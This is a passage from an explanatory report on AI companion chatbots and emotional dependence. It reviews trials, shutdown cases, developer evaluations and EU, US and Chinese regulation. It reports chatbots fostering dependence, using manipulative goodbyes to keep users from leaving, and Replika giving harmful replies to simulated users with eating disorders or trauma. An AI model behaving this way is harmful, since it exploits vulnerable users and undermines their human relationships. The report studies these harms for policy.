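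A second randomised trial had similar results. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in the first group, a profile from a questionnaire in the second, and no information about the user in the third. The table compares the first group with the third.

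| Outcome | Effect of memory |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No significant difference |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from an AI | No significant difference |
| Accepting plausible suggestions from an AI | Slightly more (d = 0.17) |
| Personal disclosures per conversation | 3.3 instead of 3.0 (borderline) |
| Approval of asking chatbots for advice | Slightly lower (d = −0.23) |

The extra disclosure amounts to about one more personal detail every three conversations. The results for plausible suggestions and approval came from exploratory tests with no correction for the number of tests, so either could be due to chance.

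People felt closer to the chatbot each day whether or not it remembered them. Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice after using either the chatbot with memory or the one that knew nothing about them, so a cap on memory would not have prevented this drop. People whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts, perhaps because a profile feels more like a database than a friend. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the drop came from talking to AI.

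So far, the trials give the cap little support. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even people whose chatbot had no memory rated it 13 points more personalised if it was warm. The cap could still prove useful for relationships that last years, since five days or four weeks of shared history may be too little to matter. Participants also talked on a fixed schedule, so neither trial could show whether memory brings people back more often.

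A cap would also have drawbacks. A chatbot without memory could never tell the payroll clerk that she kept mentioning her overtime. Memory can help with safety too. OpenAI combines warning signs from different conversations to detect risks that no single message reveals. Quan and colleagues found that users of the PAIR agent linked feeling supported to its updated memory, although the study had no version without memory for comparison.

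Letting users see, correct and delete what a system remembers seems a better rule than a fixed cap. It would also serve people who want privacy.

### Checking emotional range during planned pauses

The system would pause at times the user had agreed to in advance, so that she could check whether it had been blunting her feelings. The pauses could also show how quickly she recovers from bad news without help, which designers could use to decide whether the system should gradually reduce its support.

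The support for planned pauses is an analogy with antidepressants and with research on everyday moods. Nobody has tested them as a safeguard for users of these systems. A pause also removes help, so a system should not schedule one during a crisis. Wang and colleagues warn that long-term measurement creates surveillance risks. An employer should never see a record of an employee's emotional range.

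### Sudden withdrawal and gradual endings

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, recounts that users wrote about losing a partner and that moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. Within weeks, the company began restoring the feature, and its chief executive later acknowledged that the update had taken away each Replika's personality. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed later that year, users organised digital funerals.

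These reactions are less surprising given how close some users felt. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been unusually solitary.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, searched 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums for accounts of such endings. People who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely. People who believed the change was reversible often got stuck trying to repair the old personality, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Even so, one married man who deleted his app to spend more time with his family wrote that he felt broken.

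These patterns come from people who were upset enough to post, and those who chose to leave may already have been ready to. The patterns still suggest that a company should say clearly whether a change is permanent. A partial restoration like Replika's may comfort users but also give them a reason to keep trying.

A gradual ending would include several weeks' notice, a chance to say goodbye and help in finding other support. The best evidence for notice is a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, which, according to Wang and colleagues, found that a warning reduces people's reactions to the loss. Notice doesn't remove the sadness, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder in its final week even though the end was planned.

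Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed prototypes, including a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan is clear from the start. They write that no major platform had deliberately designed such an ending.

Delay can harm users if the product is dangerous. A company that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm should stop that behaviour the same day, even if it closes the rest of the service gradually.

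### Stricter defaults for minors

Minors could get a version that excludes romantic role play, reminds them to take breaks and encourages them more to talk to trusted adults. The case for this relies mostly on argument, because the main trials of warmth, daily use and manipulative goodbyes recruited only adults. Young people are still learning to manage their feelings, but the closest evidence on that learning comes from small children using tablets. Reports of suicides by teenage users are a reason for caution even without proof that a chatbot caused them.

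Character.AI banned people under 18 from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and a lawsuit over his death. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but report that some users called it "absolute hell". Giving teenagers notice and keeping limited support available for a while might protect them with less distress.

Age checks are also sometimes wrong, so some adults will get the teenage version and some teenagers will get the adult one. Advice to talk to a parent won't help a teenager whose parent is the problem, so the system should also suggest teachers, counsellors and other adults.

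### How developers define and measure emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI made the test part of its standard pre-release safety testing when it launched GPT-5.1. In the current version, simulated users try to draw out replies that break the policies over a long conversation, and the score is the share of replies that follow them.

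OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these scores for emotional reliance. The second row comes from a separate set of difficult cases that tests stricter rules for users under 18.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with simulated users | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Rules for under-18s | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

The August models scored slightly lower, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant drop on either test and no increase in bad replies about emotional reliance during live testing. OpenAI chose test cases that earlier models had handled badly, so ordinary users should see far fewer failures.

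A system can score well on individual replies and still fail often in long conversations. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the policy, about 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply. At 1.1%, about 20% would. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the 55% and 20% figures.

A chatbot could also follow the policy in every reply while its user gradually stopped calling her friends.

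OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of all ages, the model is supposed to avoid encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. On a service with 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The number depends heavily on OpenAI's threshold for "heightened".

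Anthropic addresses the same problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support, and it accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. These aims are sensible, but they are not evidence of how often a model meets them. The problem is harder for companion app companies because they sell an ongoing relationship.

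### Independent tests and the IEEE standard

Outside researchers have begun to test AI companions. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users with problems such as depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. They had these users talk to paid Replika accounts set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, and collected 1,674 replies.

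About 15% of Replika's replies to simulated users were labelled harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food, and 56% when users with post-traumatic stress talked about substance use. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, and almost never disapproval, even when a user described something dangerous. Each conversation had at most 15 turns, so the rates for single topics are based on a few dozen replies at most. AI models played the users and labelled the replies, so the figures are better for finding weak spots than for estimating what real users experience.

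Another benchmark, INTIMA, tests whether models encourage companionship or maintain boundaries. *Emotional AI and the Rise of Pseudo-Intimacy* (Babu, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reports that on this benchmark, encouraging companionship was still more common than maintaining boundaries across commercial systems.

IEEE 7014, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2024, covers ethical practice in designing and using systems with emulated empathy, meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotional states. It applies to wearables and rooms that adjust themselves as well as chatbots, so it fits continuous management better than a test of chatbot replies does. Following the standard can help a company spot risks early and document its choices, but it doesn't show that users are better off.

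### Whether limits take help from isolated people

Strict limits could hurt people who have few alternatives. Companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term, and may offer the only warm conversation someone can have late at night. Many people clearly value these relationships. In Fabes's sample of Reddit posts, 2,500 were about the writer's own chatbot, and 33% of those expressed positive feelings, 18% negative and 16% mixed. The balance may be different among other users, because Fabes searched enthusiast forums for phrases such as "I love" and "soulmate".

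This objection is weak against some limits. An isolated person loses nothing when a chatbot lets her leave, asks about her goals or stops trying to increase her screen time. The objection is stronger against bans for teenagers, gradual reductions in support and limits on warmth, which remove something that people want and may need.

Babu and colleagues suggest adjusting limits to the person, with lighter limits for people who have strong support and use AI in moderation, and more encouragement towards human contact as risk rises. They treat long evening use as one sign of risk, which would wrongly flag a nurse who works nights. No trial has tested their proposal.

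Nguyen and colleagues argue for stepping in only when worrying behaviours recur and combine, since a single plea for comfort means little. Openly available language models could detect 12 of their 14 signs of overreliance reasonably well. However, this requires software to monitor people's most private conversations. Running the check on the user's own device and showing them the result first would reduce the intrusion.

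### The limits ranked by evidence

The limits are ranked by how well the evidence supports them, not by importance. Evidence on chatbots applies only indirectly to systems that act all day without being asked.

| Limit | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing discourages leaving | Randomised experiment with a chatbot, which measured how long people stayed | Lost revenue; needs an exception for crises |
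| 2. Warmth is limited | Randomised chatbot trial: less wanting, but no gain in health | Less pleasant conversations; a small cut may backfire |
| 3. Engagement is not rewarded | Randomised chatbot trial shows that first impressions mislead; the limit itself is untested | Slower and dearer ways to measure benefit |
| 4. Users are pointed to other people | Randomised chatbot trial shows a shift away from humans; prompts are untested | Can be annoying or unsafe |
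| 5. Service ends gradually | One study of advance warning, and users' posts about companion chatbots | Keeps a flawed product running longer |
| 6. The system asks before acting | Measured sensor errors and a few interviews | Interruptions and missed distress |
| 7. The user sets the goal | Analogy with experiments on people's own emotional goals | Effort; people can choose badly |
| 8. Support fades as skill grows | Analogy with skills training and a short chatbot course | May withdraw help too soon |
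| 9. Minors get stricter defaults | Argument, individual cases and analogy with young children | Errors about age; less help for isolated teenagers |
| 10. Pauses check emotional range | Analogy with antidepressants and mood research | Lost support and a sensitive record |
| 11. Memory is capped | Correlation in favour, but two randomised chatbot trials found little effect | Missed patterns and less personal help |

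## What the law restricts and requires

China requires AI companion services to let users leave without obstruction, and from January 2027 Washington State will restrict chatbots that flatter minors or discourage them from taking breaks. But most laws cover only part of the cycle of sensing a user's emotions and responding to them. The European Union mainly regulates how systems sense emotion, while China and several American states mainly regulate how chatbots behave in conversation. A system that adjusts a room to its owner's pulse without conversing falls under the first kind of law but largely outside the second.

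### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice, pulse or typing rhythm. A call centre can't analyse its workers' voices for anger, though it may analyse its customers' voices. Software that judges a worker's mood only from the words she types falls outside the ban.

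The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission reads both narrowly. The medical exception covers treatment, for instance with a certified medical device, but not general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep.

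The law makes no exception for workers who agree. An employer can't hand out stress-tracking watches as a perk, even to employees who want them. This makes sense because few people can freely refuse what their manager offers.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation everywhere, including at home. A regulator has to show four things:

1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
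2. The aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone made a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The company need not have intended the harm. A companion app that uses guilt to stop users leaving might meet the first three conditions, but an extra minute of chat would be unlikely to count as significant harm. A lonely user who spent her savings on the app would have a much stronger case.

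A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't list loneliness or grief. According to the Act's preamble, neither ban affects lawful psychological treatment.

### What companies must tell people, and what the EU postponed

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but Article 50 requires a business that uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some criminal investigations. Companies must also make clear that a chatbot is an AI unless this is obvious.

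In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to amend the Act (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed several deadlines, but the law firm VdA confirms that the duties to disclose emotion recognition and chatbots still took effect on 2 August 2026. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

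The main postponement is for high-risk systems, which include most lawful emotion recognition. Their makers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. For biometric systems, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The duty to inform is fairly limited. A company must tell a wearer that her watch infers her emotions, but the article doesn't require it to tell her which emotional state the system aims for. The duty also applies only to systems that use biometric data, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that infers dread from a user's typed messages.

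### Inferred emotions as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in text as well as in facial images and pulse readings. If a company records "probably anxious" on a user's account, that guess is personal data even if it is wrong. The user can ask the company to show, correct or delete it.

The GDPR's protection for a guess about a user's emotions depends on what the guess reveals. Health data gets special protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use it. A record suggesting three months of depression probably counts as health data, while a note that someone enjoyed a song probably doesn't. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, which supports treating the depression record as health data. Biometric data gets special protection only when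 a company uses it to identify someone, so the rule may not cover software that detects a smile without identifying the person.

Uğuz (2025) argues in *To Regulate or to Be Regulated?* that these distinctions leave a loophole, since some emotion data isn't personal and some personal emotion data isn't sensitive. For example, a shop camera that counts smiles without storing faces might not collect personal data. The loophole matters less for a system that manages one person's mood for months, because it has to link its records to that person.

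### What an adult's home system may do

An employee can still buy a watch that infers stress and dims her lights. In the EU, its maker must tell her about the emotion recognition, get her explicit consent if the data reveals something about her health, and let her see and delete her records. From December 2027, it must also meet the rules for high-risk systems. None of these rules requires evidence that the watch leaves her better off, or that she could manage without it. If the maker claimed that the watch treats an illness, medical device rules would require more evidence.

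The table summarises how the main rules apply to adults. Other laws, such as those on employment or consumer protection, may apply too.

| | EU AI Act | California, Oregon and Washington chatbot laws | China's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot that reads text | Must disclose that it is AI | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant | Must disclose that it is AI | Often covered | Covered if it provides sustained emotional interaction |
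| Watch and room that adjust silently at home | Must disclose emotion recognition | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Employer's analysis of workers' voices | Banned | Not covered | Probably not covered |

### California and the states that followed

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a human, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the three West Coast laws.

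| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling all users it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start and every three hours |
| Reminding minors | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every hour |
| Responding to distress | Crisis referral for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same, with "additional intervention" if distress continues | The same, and also covers eating disorders |
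| Emotional tactics towards minors | No limit | No rewards designed to prolong use, and no simulated emotional dependence | No excessive praise, encouragement of isolation or prompts to return for companionship |
| Lawsuits by individuals | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages | Allowed under the state's consumer protection law |

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against strategies that manipulate users' emotions to keep them engaged, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not include this requirement.

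All three laws cover "companion chatbots", a term that may include ChatGPT. California's test is whether a system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, as Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243*. Washington also uses a test of capability, and a modern general-purpose assistant would probably meet both tests. Oregon's test depends on what a chatbot does, such as remembering users, starting emotional conversations and keeping up personal ones, so an assistant with memory might meet it with one user and not with another. All three laws exempt some customer service tools, video game features and voice assistants.

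California has since passed a stricter law for minors, SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine and which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. The bill tracker GovBuddy (2026) adds that companies must assess the risks to users and undergo independent audits. The audits are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. California laws signed in September take effect the following January unless a statute provides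 otherwise.

American adults get much less protection than minors. They get disclosures and crisis referrals, but no state has a dedicated law against making adults emotionally dependent, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft, which officials published in December 2025, left it unclear whether the measures would cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

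The main duties appear in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text:

- **Dependence.** Companies may not pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. They may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or causing dependence a goal of the service. If they notice signs of excessive dependence, they must remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI. Everyone also gets a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
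- **Emotional states.** If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If someone is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- **Minors.** Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Companies must also provide a minors' mode with time limits and controls for guardians.
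- **Leaving and closing.** A service must stop when a user asks to leave. A company that plans to close its service must give notice, but the rules set no minimum period.

The ban on certain goals is unusual because it regulates the emotional state a system aims for. A company could break it even if each of its chatbot's replies looked harmless. The rule on mood swings, by contrast, makes calm the legal target, which is sensible for someone in a panic. But the text doesn't define "extreme", so a cautious company might also soothe a worker who is justifiably furious about unpaid wages.

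A service needs a safety assessment when it launches and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Large companies will worry more about the regulators' power to suspend a service than about these fines.

### What happened to Chinese users

Three of China's largest AI apps withdrew their customised characters around the time the rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the withdrawal dates and what users could save.

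| App | Characters withdrawn | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Users had to copy them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 10 or 15 July, depending on the notice | Ended with the withdrawal |

Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qianwen about 166 million, though only some of them used these characters. Public notice of both withdrawals came less than two weeks before 15 July.

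The rules don't ban virtual partners for adults, and dedicated companion apps such as Xingye and Maoxiang kept running. Yuan and colleagues stress that the timing doesn't prove the rules caused the withdrawals. Some users blamed the regulators, while others suspected that ByteDance wanted to move them to Maoxiang, which it also owns and recommended to people who wanted to create new characters. Both may be partly right. The rules don't define continuing emotional interaction precisely, so the simplest way for a general assistant to avoid being covered by them is to remove its companion characters.

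The researchers analysed 89 discussions on the social network RedNote. Users exported conversations, moved their companions to other apps and helped strangers do the same. Some felt their companion had returned, but others found the copy had the right name and history but the wrong manner. One described it as losing a lover a second time. Many would have accepted age checks, time reminders or reasonable charges if they could have kept an existing companion.

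These were people upset enough to post, and 14 of the 34 sampled posts from after the shutdown had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions. Just Security also mentions parents who were relieved by the shutdown because their small children had been using AI companions heavily.

The Maoxiang app restricted minors more than the law requires. Its minors' mode offered only four characters: a homework helper and three tutors. But the app's privacy policy mostly left it to users or guardians to turn the mode on, and a child could avoid it by registering with an adult's details.

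### Noticing distress without watching everyone

A chatbot can refer suicidal users to a crisis line only if software checks everyone's messages for signs that they need help. Laws that require companies to detect distress therefore require some of the emotional surveillance that privacy law is meant to limit.

How much monitoring a law requires depends on what triggers a company's duty to act. California's duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which a program can often detect in a single message. Oregon's also covers the intent to self-harm, which a user may never state, so the Future of Privacy Forum expects companies to rely on inferred signals. China's rule on dependence requires the most monitoring, because a company can hardly recognise dependence without a record of how someone's use changes.

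China tries to protect privacy by restricting what companies do with users' data after collecting it. They may not pass conversations to third parties or train models on sensitive ones without consent, and users can copy and delete their histories. But users must provide their age and a guardian or emergency contact when required, and the company must contact that person in a crisis.

In the EU, a note that a user may be suicidal is health data. The GDPR allows companies to use such data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is unable to consent. A chatbot company would therefore usually need to get the user's explicit consent before a crisis.

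False alarms make the conflict worse. Suppose 1,500 of a service's million users are dependent on it, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 1,350 dependent users and 9,985 others, so about 12% of its warnings would be right. These figures are invented, and emotion recognition has been far less accurate than this in daily life. A mistaken reminder on the screen does little harm, but a mistaken message to a parent could reveal something that a teenager had told nobody else, or alert the person she was afraid of.

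The intrusion of monitoring users for distress is easier to justify when the law relies on what users openly say, lets companies contact outsiders only when there is immediate danger, and bars companies from using the results for any other purpose. Such a law would miss people who only hint that they are in trouble, and it would do little about dependence, which users rarely mention.

### Laws about conversations, effects over weeks

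Crisis referrals, disclosures and break reminders all respond to events within a single conversation, but the clearest effects in the chatbot trials built up over weeks of short conversations. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, each person had 20 short conversations totalling 100 to 200 minutes. None would have been long enough to trigger China's two-hour reminder, yet people with warm chatbots finished the month keener on AI companionship.

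Just Security similarly criticizes American law, arguing that a product can harm users by creating dependence even if it never mentions self-harm or pretends to be human. The article proposes a federal rule that treats dependence as a risk in its own right, for adults as well as children. China has moved toward such a rule, but its safety assessment has no separate category for dependence. The EU's ban on manipulation could in principle cover harms that accumulate over time, because the Act's preamble includes them. A regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant and came from a decision the user would not otherwise have made.

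The reply is that gradual effects are hard to prove and harder to enforce against. Just Security concedes that what is harmless comfort for one person can be dependence for another. In the month-long trial, about 25% of people with warm chatbots showed signs of dependence, compared with 21% of those with cold ones. If warmth caused the whole difference and prevented no cases, it was responsible for only about one in six of the cases among people with warm chatbots. An American civil court usually asks whether something more likely than not caused the harm, and no single user could show that from these figures.

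Lawmakers can ban specific tactics, as Washington's law does for minors, so that nobody has to prove a particular child became dependent. But the law doesn't define "excessive praise", so companies may also remove harmless encouragement. Its ban on urging minors to keep things from "trusted adults" could also make a chatbot less useful to a child whose parent is violent.

Regulators could also require companies to test how a product affects groups of users over several weeks. California's new risk assessments and audits might develop into something like this, although the law's published summaries don't mention such trials. The trials would need to be large, since a trial with 2,028 people barely detected the effect of warmth on dependence. They would also be slow, so a company might replace the model before the results came in.
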